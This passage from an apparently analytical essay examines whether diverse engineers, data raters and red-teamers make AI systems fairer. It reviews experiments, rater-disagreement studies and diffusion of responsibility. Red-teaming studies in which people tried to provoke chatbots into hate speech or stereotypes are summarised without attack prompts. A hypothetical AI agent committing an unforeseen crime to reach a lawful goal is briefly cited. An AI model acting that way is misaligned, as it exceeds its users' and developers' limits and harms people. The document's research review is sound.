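The study did not compare authors by gender or race, so it can't show whether a more diverse field would have produced different papers. Highly cited papers are also atypical, and some are pure theory with no particular use to discuss. The study does show that a researcher could reach the top of the field without mentioning who might be harmed.

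Later work shows some change. ICML and other conferences have introduced requirements on social impact (*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work*, 2024), so more papers now probably mention harm, if only because they have to. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) used word lists to look for ten values, including fairness and social implications, in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Seven of the ten became more common in AI, but the researchers did not name which seven.

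*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) rated papers from two AI ethics conferences on how seriously they dealt with disparities between groups. The share of papers in the top two of four categories rose from 12% in 2018 to 37% in 2021.

The most recent figures come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. AI safety, which the paper defined as work on misuse, loss of control and similar dangers from highly capable systems, grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook AI ethics. Harm is therefore a much bigger subject than it was in 2019, but only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it central. The low count for race is partly due to the method, since each paper could have only one label and the definition of ethics included discrimination.

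Silva and Oduro found 254 papers focused on race across all subjects, and 55% of them appeared at three ethics conferences. About 1 paper in 12 at those conferences focused on race, compared with about 1 in 600 at the other seven.

### Interest, hiring, money and assigned topics

Publication records do not show why researchers worked on a subject. Women may write more about fairness because they care more about it, perhaps because they have been treated unfairly themselves, which would support the idea that new people bring new problems. But the records would look the same if speech recognition laboratories turned women away and fairness groups did not. Tint suggests that several such causes work together: students follow role models who resemble them, professors may favour applicants like themselves, and women feel more welcome in subfields that already have many women.

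Money and equipment also limit what people can study. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that after 2012, when AI research began to need far more computing power, large technology firms and elite universities crowded out middle-ranked universities at the main AI conferences. Historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions were also under-represented at these conferences. Researchers without expensive hardware can't train a large model but can still examine how a city uses an algorithm, so some may study social effects because that research is more affordable.

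Finally, someone else may have picked the topic, since supervisors assign projects to students and managers assign tasks to employees. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing the topics doctoral applicants say they want to study with the topics they later publish on. If women and men named similar interests at the start but later published on different topics, choice alone would be a poor explanation.

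Critics of diversity efforts in the field object that institutions steer people from under-represented groups into "diversity" topics, which earn them less credit. The evidence for steering is indirect. Tint treats the concentration of women in fairness research as partly a success, because people in the subfield have made it welcoming, and partly a sign of exclusion elsewhere.

*A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP* (Field, Waseem and colleagues, 2021) found only 79 papers that dealt with race in any depth in the main NLP archive, and concluded that the field had "siloed" race "as a niche topic". Only 4 of the 79 concerned core tasks such as working out the grammar of a sentence, although tools for these tasks can work badly on African American English. Birhane and colleagues add that researchers value new methods far more than criticism of existing data sets, and much work on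 bias consists of such criticism.

Tao and Varshney predicted that mainstream researchers would discount work that draws on lived experience. Their example is a public argument in June 2020 over software that sharpened blurred photographs and turned Black, Hispanic and Asian faces into white-looking ones. Yann LeCun, a prominent researcher at Facebook, blamed training data that consisted mainly of white faces. Timnit Gebru, a Black researcher who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that the harm could not be blamed on data alone and told him to listen to people from marginalised communities. One argument can't establish a general pattern, and LeCun's point about the data was correct but incomplete. A proper test would compare the promotions and pay of fairness researchers with those of equally productive colleagues in other subfields.

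Steering women and Black researchers into fairness work affects products as well as careers. A company could hire many more of these researchers, put most of them in a fairness group and leave the teams that choose the training data unchanged. Its workforce would be more diverse and it would publish more on bias, but the people most likely to notice a fault would still work on different teams from those who could prevent it.

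## Experiments comparing developers of different backgrounds

Few researchers have given developers of different backgrounds the same task and compared the resulting systems. Cowgill and colleagues ran the largest such study in 2019, a field experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers.

### One task under four conditions

Each engineer wrote a program to predict how good people are at maths from the biographical details in a job application. The data came from a survey of adult skills by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The engineers trained their programs on part of the survey and applied them to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, producing 8.2 million predictions in all. Everyone in the survey had taken a standard maths test, so the researchers could check the predictions against real scores. An employer can't make this check, because it never learns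 how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

About four-fifths of the engineers were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. These students had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% had worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The others were freelancers with an average of 3.9 years' experience, whom the researchers hired online.

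The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four conditions:

| Condition | Training data | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Skewed | A note that the data might be biased |
| Guidance | Skewed | The same note, plus a short paper on correcting skewed samples |

In the plan that Cowgill and colleagues registered, the skewed data favoured people who fit the stereotype of someone good at maths, which disadvantaged women. A program trained on these data would underestimate women. The guidance paper explained in plain language how to compensate, for example by giving more weight to groups that the sample underrepresents. If women with engineering degrees are 2% of the training data and 6% of the population, the program can count each of them three times.

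The researchers also varied the rewards. Within each condition, students faced one of two accuracy thresholds for passing the assignment and could earn one of two levels of extra credit for doing better. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. The researchers scored everyone's programs on representative data, including those trained on skewed data, so correcting the skew improved an engineer's score.

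To measure bias, the researchers included candidates in the test data who were identical except for gender. If f(x, g) is the score that a program predicts for a person with details x and gender g, its bias on this test is

f(x, man) − f(x, woman)

Suppose a program predicts 280 points for a male accountant and 268 for a woman with the same age, education and job history. The 12-point gap can only come from how the program uses gender. But a program that ignores gender would show no gap on this test, even if it predicted lower scores for people who had taken career breaks, which women do more often. Comparing the predictions with real scores can reveal that kind of bias too.

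### Effects of data, advice and background

Biased training data caused most of the bias in the programs, and about a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers' extra effort. Engineers with representative data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to the rewards. Cowgill and colleagues attribute this to good data making each additional hour of work more productive.

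The advice worked less well. The simple reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic, but did little to reduce bias. Engineers who understood the technical guidance did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

The researchers found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code, or that engineers who scored low on an implicit association test did. The test uses reaction times to estimate how readily someone links men with careers and women with family. If the result holds, a company could not make its programs fairer just by picking engineers who score low on such a test.

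VentureBeat first reported the finding as showing that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected its headline and text because they misinterpreted the results. The mistake probably arose from another result, that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors. This pattern was clearest for gender. If one man's program overestimated a candidate, another man's was likely to do so too. When the researchers averaged predictions from a man and a woman, the result was more accurate than an average from two men.

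### Why averaging improves accuracy but not fairness

The gain from averaging follows from a standard formula. Take two programs that predict maths scores for the same group of women. For each woman, a program's error is its prediction minus her real score. Suppose both programs' errors have variance s², a measure of how widely they scatter around their own average, and that the errors have correlation r, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The average of the two errors, e₁ and e₂, then has variance

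Var((e₁ + e₂)/2) = (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4 = s²(1 + r)/2

Averaging reduces the variance to 0.9s² if r is 0.8, and to 0.7s² if r is 0.4. These values are illustrative, but they show why a partner who makes different mistakes is more useful than one who makes the same mistakes.

A bias that both programs share survives the averaging. Suppose each program underestimates women by 5 points on average, and s is 10 points. The mean squared error, which was the measure of accuracy in the experiment, is the square of the bias plus the variance:

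| Prediction | Average error for women | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | −5 | 100 | 125 |
| Average of two, r = 0.8 | −5 | 90 | 115 |
| Average of two, r = 0.4 | −5 | 70 | 95 |

The less similar pair is more accurate, but it underestimates women by just as much as a single engineer does. Adding more engineers reduces the variance, which is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n for n programs and falls towards rs² as n grows, but the average error stays at −5.

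Averaging would reduce bias if the engineers' biases differed. If men's programs underestimated women by 5 points and women's programs by only 1, the average would be 3 points too low. The experiment found no evidence of such a difference. The correlated errors therefore suggest that mixed pairs predict better, but give little reason to think they treat women more fairly. Even after its correction, the VentureBeat article confused accuracy with fairness when it concluded that more diverse teams would reduce "compounding biases".

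The pairs were also hypothetical, because the researchers combined the work of people who had built their programs separately, whereas a real team usually discusses a problem and releases one program. A company that wants to average predictions can get varied errors more cheaply, for example by asking its engineers to use different methods. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that some machine learning techniques already combine models on much the same principle.

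Cowgill and colleagues describe the information added by a partner of the other gender as "uncorrelated", which would make r zero and halve the variance. But the errors can hardly be literally uncorrelated. Nearly every engineer, male or female, will make too low a prediction for someone who is much better at maths than their CV suggests, and this alone makes the errors positively correlated.

### How much the null result rules out

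The absence of a detectable difference between groups is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ engineers, the smallest average difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

2.8σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here σ is the standard deviation of bias across the engineers' programs. Women were 29% of the engineers, or about 116 of 400, which gives a detectable difference of about 0.3σ. If programs typically varied by 10 points in how much they underestimated women, the experiment would probably have detected an advantage for female engineers of 3 points or more, but could easily have missed one of 1 point. So the result is reasonable evidence against a large gender difference on this task.

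The evidence on race is much weaker. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, or about 20 people, five in each condition. By the same formula, the smallest detectable difference is more than 0.6σ, so the experiment could have missed even a sizeable advantage. Another 52% of the engineers were East Asian, 28% were white and 15% were Indian. The published summary does not define "minority". If the term covers everyone who isn't white, more than nine in ten of the minority engineers were Asian, and the result provides almost no evidence about Black or Latino engineers in particular.

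The researchers skewed the data against women, and the swap test changed only gender. A Black engineer's experience of racism might help them spot a program that underestimates Black applicants, but there is less reason to expect it to help them spot bias against women.

The engineers may not have been able to tell which part of the data concerned gender. According to Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, the experimenters disguised the names of the variables. An engineer who has seen women lose out after a career break can't use that knowledge if the relevant column has a meaningless label. The engineers also worked alone on a fixed problem, but Fazelpour and De-Arteaga accept that many real engineers work under similar restrictions. For a company that gives its engineers a fixed brief and a fixed data set, the null result suggests that changing who receives the brief would do little.

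The scoring may also have hidden differences in how much the engineers cared about bias. Removing it earned everyone a better mark, so the experiment compared their skill more than their concern. Companies often test a program on data with the same skew as the training data. Correcting the skew then makes the program look less accurate, and an engineer has to argue for doing it anyway. People who expect the bias to harm them might be more willing to make that argument, but the experiment could not test this.

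Some details of the registered plan are also reasons for caution. Cowgill and colleagues registered it 17 days after the experiment's listed start date. They planned to recruit 200 freelancers but ended up with 60, so the results depend mostly on students. The public part of the plan mentions comparing men with other programmers but not comparing racial groups, and its entry for the smallest detectable effect is blank.

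Cowgill and colleagues posted a 44-page working paper on the experiment in June 2020, and a conference published a three-page version. Cowgill's CV lists only the conference version, though it also covers papers under review and in progress (Cowgill 2026). The experiment is widely cited, but no other team seems to have published a replication.

A better test for differences by race would need about 1,800 people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, if Black and Latino engineers again made up 5% of the sample. If researchers recruited equal numbers of Black or Latino engineers and others, they would need only about 350. Comparing whole teams would take several times as many people, since each team would count as a single observation.

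### Choosing features for a loan system

In a smaller experiment that gave participants more room for judgement, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 54 software students to work in pairs for about an hour on plans for a fictional bank's AI system to assess credit risk and help approve loans (*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*). Each pair rated 24 proposed features from 1 (do not build) to 4 (build first) and gave reasons.

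Three reviewers from different disciplines had sorted the features beforehand. Eight promoted fair treatment, such as considering other evidence for customers with a short credit history. Eight risked unfairness, such as flagging applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The other eight, such as automatic document checks, did not affect fairness. The students did not know the categories.

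Magalhães and colleagues paired the students at random and asked about their backgrounds only afterwards, on anonymous forms. They then compared 13 "LGBTQ-diverse" pairs, in which at least one student identified as LGBTQ, with 14 pairs of heterosexual students. The forms also asked about gender and race, but the researchers chose sexual orientation because it divided the pairs almost evenly. The experiment therefore does not test the effects of gender or race. The researchers plan to study gender next and then ethnicity.

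| Average number of features per pair | LGBTQ-diverse | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features rated 1 (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Risky features rated 2 or 3 | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Fair features rated 4 (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Fair features rated 2 or 3 | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Right decisions: fair rated 4 or risky rated 1 (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Errors: fair rated 1 or risky rated 4 (out of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

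The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected about one more risky feature than the other pairs. But they gave top priority to fewer of the fair features, so they led by less than half a correct decision out of 16.

Even the difference in rejections is less impressive than it looks. If each pair rated all eight risky features, subtracting the ratings of 1, 2 and 3 leaves about 1.5 features that the LGBTQ-diverse pairs wanted to build first, and 1.4 for the others, so both groups were about equally likely to prioritize a risky feature. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected some features that the other pairs rated 2 or 3. That could matter in practice, because a feature with a middling score may well get built later, but the groups differed more in how firmly they opposed risky features than in how well they spotted the worst ones. The same subtraction gives 2.23 errors per pair for the LGBTQ-diverse pairs and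 2.21 for the others, instead of the published 2.15 and 2.29, so the small advantage in errors may be due to a miscount.

Magalhães and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was so small, but a rough test is possible for the biggest difference. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected 68 of 104 risky features, and the other pairs rejected 60 of 112. If every rating were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Each pair supplied eight of the ratings, so the evidence is probably weaker than that. The word "promotes" in the paper's title is much too strong for this evidence.

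The experiment also cannot separate the effect of a mixed pair from the effect of the individuals in it, because students were paired at random but being LGBTQ was not randomly assigned. LGBTQ students may be quicker to reject a discriminatory feature even when working alone. The pairs with an LGBTQ member may also have contained more women, since the researchers note that other characteristics were unevenly spread. The students had volunteered, and those who care about fairness may have been more eager to take part. Comparing LGBTQ students who work alone, with each other and with heterosexual partners would help separate these explanations.

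The written reasons do suggest a difference in approach. LGBTQ-diverse pairs referred more often to inclusion and discrimination, while the other pairs wrote more about balancing ethics with profit and project needs, though one LGBTQ-diverse pair said it had looked for ways to reduce the bank's risks and increase its profit. This difference is much smaller than the benefits developers described when de Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed them about their own diverse teams.

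### Team diversity and performance in other fields

Research on teams in general has far larger samples, though it measures performance and not bias. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines 2,638 results from 615 earlier reports, found through searches in 13 languages. Demographic diversity (such as gender, ethnicity and age), diversity in job experience and diversity in ways of thinking all had positive average correlations with performance, but each average was below 0.1.

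A correlation of 0.1 is very small. It means differences in diversity account for 1% of the variation in performance between teams (0.1² = 0.01). A team more diverse than about 84% of others would, on average, perform better than about 54% of them, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

Wallrich and colleagues also list the results of earlier meta-analyses, which are similarly small and often point in opposite directions:

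| Year | Type of diversity | Outcome | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Gender, ethnicity or age | Performance | −0.03 |
| 2009 | Education, job function or length of service | Performance | 0.04 |
| 2009 | Demographic background (a separate analysis) | Performance | −0.13 |
| 2010 | Culture | Performance | −0.02 |
| 2010 | Culture | Creativity | 0.16 |
| 2012 | Demographic | Performance | −0.02 |
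| 2015 | Demographic variety | Performance | 0.07 |

An average near zero can hide benefits in some settings and harms in others. Wallrich and colleagues found that correlations were more positive for complex or creative tasks, and in cultures with less emphasis on hierarchy and group loyalty. However, few correlations were substantial even in favourable settings. The measure of complexity was also crude. The researchers say in *Diversity and Team Performance*, the study's manuscript, that they graded tasks by the education or expertise required, which put professional sports teams in the most complex category.

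Rater prejudice may partly explain some negative results. The 2012 meta-analysis found a small negative correlation (−0.05) between demographic diversity and team performance when people rated the performance, but no significant correlation when it was measured objectively. Prejudice could produce that pattern, but so could a shortage of studies with objective measures, which would make a real correlation harder to detect.

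Most of these results come from observing existing teams, so diverse teams may also differ from others in their funding, managers or type of work. The outcomes include productivity and financial results, and a lending program that wrongly turned away Black applicants could count as a success on those measures. The meta-analyses therefore can't settle whether diverse teams build fairer systems, but they make it unwise to assume a large benefit without direct evidence. One of the 2009 analyses found that gender and ethnic diversity were more negatively associated with performance in sectors where most of the staff were alike in those respects, which is particularly relevant to machine learning, where a large majority of workers are men.

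## Experiments on who labels data and tests models

Much of what a model learns about harm comes from raters. When raters label comments as offensive or not, a model trained on those labels learns to imitate them. For chatbots, raters read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. In red teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful output, raters decide which attempts succeeded.

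A rater's background could matter more than an engineer's. The engineers in Cowgill's experiment predicted maths scores, so their predictions could be checked against the real scores. There is no such score for whether a joke about Muslims is offensive. The model is judged against the raters' own judgments, so if they all miss an insult, a check by similar raters will miss it too.

### Matching raters to the target of the abuse

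In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge harm differently when it concerns their own group. In January 2024, their 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying in each one to make it break one rule of a content policy. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a target group defined by race, gender or both, such as Black women. The researchers aimed to have members of the target group hold half of these conversations and non-members the other half.

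Two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Raters of conversations about hate speech and stereotypes normally belonged to the target group, but the researchers also collected some ratings from people outside it for comparison.

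| Rule | Members who saw a violation | Outsiders who saw a violation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Only the gap for hate speech is clear. For both rules together, the paper's text gives a rate of 30% for outsiders, but its tables give 39% or 38%. The 30% figure would make the overall gap look much larger. Even the figures in the tables are odd, because a combined rate should not be lower than both of the separate rates.

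The raters' explanations suggest that group members and outsiders noticed different things. Members objected more often when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype, while outsiders objected more often when it failed to challenge a user's offensive remark. Outsiders also gave the chatbot more credit for disclaimers.

Members of the target group got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for outsiders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, background affected how people recognised harm but had no detectable effect on how successfully they provoked violations.

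The size of the hate speech gap is uncertain. A standard test of two percentages treats every rating as independent, but 286 people supplied all the ratings, an average of nearly 60 each, so a few unusually strict matched raters could make the gap look more certain than it is. The instructions also told matched raters that they were best suited to judge "from the perspective of" their groups, which may have encouraged them to look for offence.

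Matching also makes it harder to compare how the chatbot treats different groups. Weidinger and colleagues found that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. But the people who judged one set of conversations were, for the most part, not the people who judged the other, so part of the difference could come from differences in the raters' standards.

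A higher rate of violations doesn't show that members were more accurate, because there was no independent answer to check against. The researchers defend matching partly on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that affected communities should have priority in judging offence against them.

### Red teaming by people who are stereotyped

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied how red-teaming affects the people who do it. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans often look down on people from these universities, who can face discrimination in hiring and dating. The study concerns educational status rather than race or gender.

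Each participant spent about 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express prejudice against graduates like them. Of their 82 attempts, they judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. The most common fault they identified was an unstated assumption that graduates of regional universities were inferior, which appeared in 35 responses. In 27 responses, the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Participants also objected when it advised them to overcome discrimination through their own efforts. An outsider might well have accepted such advice as helpful, but the researchers did not give outsiders the same task, so they could not show that the participants found more faults than others would have.

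Participants drew on discrimination they had experienced or seen, and several thought this helped them ask better follow-up questions. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 11 members of the public looked for bias in an image generator. They often found harmful images once they thought about their own lives, such as places they had lived or jobs they knew, but most did so only after the researchers told them to. A company that recruits varied testers but gives them all the same generic instructions may therefore learn little from their differences.

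The Korean participants completed psychological questionnaires before and after the task. The effect size in the table is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so a value of 1 is large.

| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
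| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | | 0.24 |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | | 0.71 |

The increases in distress and negative emotions are convincing even with 20 participants. The fall in esteem for the group is much less certain, because it barely reached statistical significance and the researchers tested many outcomes. Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some felt hurt or ashamed, and some began to accept the chatbot's claims about them. One said, "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me."

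Most participants still valued the experience and were willing to do it again, and 14 of the 20 wanted more time. They said they were proud of their skill and felt they were protecting others like them. Those who succeeded often felt hurt as well as proud.

Kim and colleagues had no control group, so they could not tell how much of the participants' distress came from seeing abuse of their own group and how much from seeing abuse at all. They also did not follow participants up to see how long the distress lasted. They took unusual care, excluding seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and providing a break, a debriefing and access to counselling. People who do this work for a living, for longer and with less support, could fare worse.

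### A hundred raters for each conversation

Most labelling projects use only three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more. In one part of the data, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 careless raters, which left 104: 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Raters answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" counted as a judgment that the conversation was unsafe.

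*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said that it would be there when the user got back. Of the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the white raters. Whether the reply passed would therefore probably have depended on whether the panel was Black or white. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap.

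They chose that conversation as an illustration, and it is not typical. The wider DICES data include 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India. Across these data, race alone had no clear effect on safety ratings once the researchers accounted for other traits, but combinations of traits had clearer effects. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were less likely.

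The majority view of the DICES raters also differed from the label given by Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe in 30% of all 350. A diverse pool of raters is therefore not always stricter than in-house experts, at least when a majority vote decides the label.

### How majority voting erases a minority view

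Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's reply that contains a phrase used to insult a small religious group. Two of the raters belong to the group, recognise the insult and object. The other eight have never heard the phrase used that way and rate the reply as safe, so the developer records the majority's answer. A model trained on this label learns that the phrase is acceptable, and the final data set doesn't show that both raters from the group objected.

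Recruiting more raters from the group would not necessarily help. If four of the ten raters were members, the reply would still pass by six votes to four. If the group makes up 14% of a population and five raters are drawn from it at random, there is a 47% chance (0.86⁵) that none of them belongs to the group. Preference ratings have the same problem. If eight in ten raters prefer an answer, a model that learns from their pooled choices will favour it, regardless of who the other two are.

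A developer could instead let the two affected raters decide, but then random error matters more. For example, suppose each affected rater flags a harmful reply 70% of the time and each other rater does so 36% of the time, the rates at which Black and white raters, respectively, flagged the lynching conversation. Suppose also that every rater wrongly flags 10% of harmless replies and that raters judge independently.

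| Rule for calling a reply unsafe | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least six of the ten raters object | 21% | Under 0.1% |
| Both affected raters object | 49% | 1% |
| Either affected rater objects | 91% | 19% |

The majority rule misses nearly four-fifths of the harmful replies. A rule that flags a reply after a single objection catches most of them, but it also flags almost a fifth of the harmless ones. The best rule depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and consulting more affected raters would reduce both. A developer can only make this choice if the data set keeps each person's rating instead of just the final vote.

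Larger crowds have the same weakness. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had 500 American adults compare pairs of cases in which AI agents behaved differently when playing members of different groups. The participants made 8,010 choices about which case more deserved a review for bias. Different people who saw the same pair agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

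Some participants accepted stereotypes because they found them believable. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than those playing men to sound an alarm when a stranger came to the door. One participant complained that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was what a woman would do. Participants gave cases about gender identity the lowest priority overall, and Alexander and colleagues warn that such rankings may hide minority views. The researchers did not compare the choices of participants from affected groups with those of others.

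### How well group membership predicts a rating

An important objection to choosing raters by race or gender is that these traits are weak predictors of how a particular person will judge. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites conflicting earlier findings. In one study, ratings of offensiveness and politeness varied with age, gender, race and education. In another, which covered eight data sets, such traits explained only a limited part of the variation.

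The DICES analysis cannot establish how much of the variation in ratings demographics explain. A model based only on which person was rating which conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variation, and adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. This small increase understates what demographics could explain, because the first model already included a level of strictness for each rater, which would reflect any general tendency of, say, older raters to be stricter. The analysis also attributes 28.1% of the variation to demographics and phase together, but this could greatly overstate the role of demographics because phase was related to the largest differences.

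A better test is to predict ratings by people who are not in the model's training data. For *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans, who judged texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education. The demographic details barely improved predictions for new raters.

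The demographic details seemed to help with raters whose other judgments the model had already learned from, but mainly when those raters had a rare combination of traits. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. Giving the model an ID number for each rater helped much more than demographics did.

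Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much different facts about a rater help to predict that person's ratings:

I = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, A)

Y is the rating, X is the item, and A is what the model knows about the rater. H is the model's average prediction error on new raters, so I is the amount by which knowing A reduces that error. Demographics reduced the error little, except in a political opinion survey, where party preference predicted answers well. A person's earlier ratings reduced it most. On the DICES data, sorting raters into just two groups by their apparent values kept 60% of the useful information in their earlier ratings, and did better than the best demographic grouping. Race, gender and age poorly predicted which group a rater belonged to.

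These results are compatible with the gap in STAR, because a group difference can be large for a few items and tiny on average. If women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to object to sexist slurs but rated everything else the same way, and one item in 20 contained such a slur, the average gap would be only one point. Most rating studies include items of every kind, while STAR compared raters only on conversations meant to produce abuse of a particular group.

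Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four data sets of hateful or offensive comments and allowed for each rater's general strictness. In two of them, no rater trait had a reliable effect by itself. But some traits mattered in combination with the content. In a third data set, for example, women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings to comments containing slurs related to prostitution. Such patterns are not very stable, though. When the researchers split that data set's raters into two halves with similar backgrounds, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

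Fewer researchers have tested whether such differences affect the finished model. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier work in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from others, and these differences affected how well models performed. But neither the STAR researchers nor Kim and colleagues reported retraining a chatbot on the ratings they collected, so their results don't show whether the differences in judgment would change how a chatbot behaves.

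### One rater as spokesperson for a group

If demographics predict individual judgments poorly, one member of a group cannot represent the rest. About 7 of the 23 Black raters did not call the lynching conversation unsafe. A company that consulted one Black rater would have had a 30% chance of hearing no clear objection, and might then have concluded that Black users would not mind. If it had consulted five people from a population with the same split, there would have been an 84% chance that a majority called the conversation unsafe.

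The categories can also hide disagreement. STAR used a single label, "Asian", but in the DICES data South Asian and East Asian women differed from white raters in opposite directions. A rater from one of these groups could give a misleading picture of the other. Sorensen and colleagues warn that grouping people by shared characteristics can obscure differences within a group or stereotype its members.

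People may also answer differently when they are asked to speak for a group. If a company asks a Black woman for the view of Black women, she may report what she thinks others would find offensive, even if she disagrees, or she may feel she must object to something. Asking for her own view avoids this, and researchers can still compare groups afterwards.

Maurer and colleagues recommend having many women of different backgrounds label comments that contain slurs against women, and using fewer raters for content that groups judge alike. This would spend money where groups are most likely to disagree and avoid making one woman responsible for the label. But it would also have women read more of the abusive material, which could cause more of the distress that the Korean participants reported.

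## Theory and experiments on divided responsibility

An engineer or rater who notices a harm can leave it for someone else to address. Psychologists and economists have tested whether people do this when others could act. Philosophers and lawyers have also asked who should be held responsible for the resulting harm.

### Three separate problems

Diffusion of responsibility is the weaker sense of duty that people feel when others could act. Darley and Latané reported the classic experiment on it in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "the problem of many hands" to the difficulty of finding the answerable person among many government officials.

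A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody deserves blame, because nobody could control or foresee what a machine did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) summarises his argument that manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can act in ways its maker could not foresee. Matthias concludes that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

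These problems can occur separately. Darley and Latané knew which participants had failed to help, so their experiment involved diffusion but no difficulty in finding who was answerable. Conversely, even if ten teams each check their own part of a product carefully, nobody may be able to trace the harm it causes.

The hypothetical skin-cancer tool trained on pale skin shows how these ideas differ. If an engineer wondered whether it worked on dark skin but assumed that the clinics would check, that was diffusion of responsibility. If a patient whose cancer the tool missed can't tell which company to complain to, that is the problem of many hands. But there was no responsibility gap, because a test on photographs of dark skin would have exposed the fault. Most algorithmic bias leaves no such gap either, because developers can measure how often a tool fails for each group, even though they can't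 predict which patients it will fail.

A responsibility gap is more plausible with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In Krook's hypothetical example, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by committing a crime that neither the user nor the developer expected. Krook proposes closing this gap by law, partly through strict liability, which applies without proof of fault.

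### Whether more bystanders mean less help

In 1964, newspapers reported that 38 people had watched a man murder Kitty Genovese in New York and done nothing. Commentators blamed apathy, but Darley and Latané suspected that the number of witnesses mattered more than their character.

In their experiment, a student sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom with what she believed were one, two or five other students. All the other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to choke and beg for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the others were doing.

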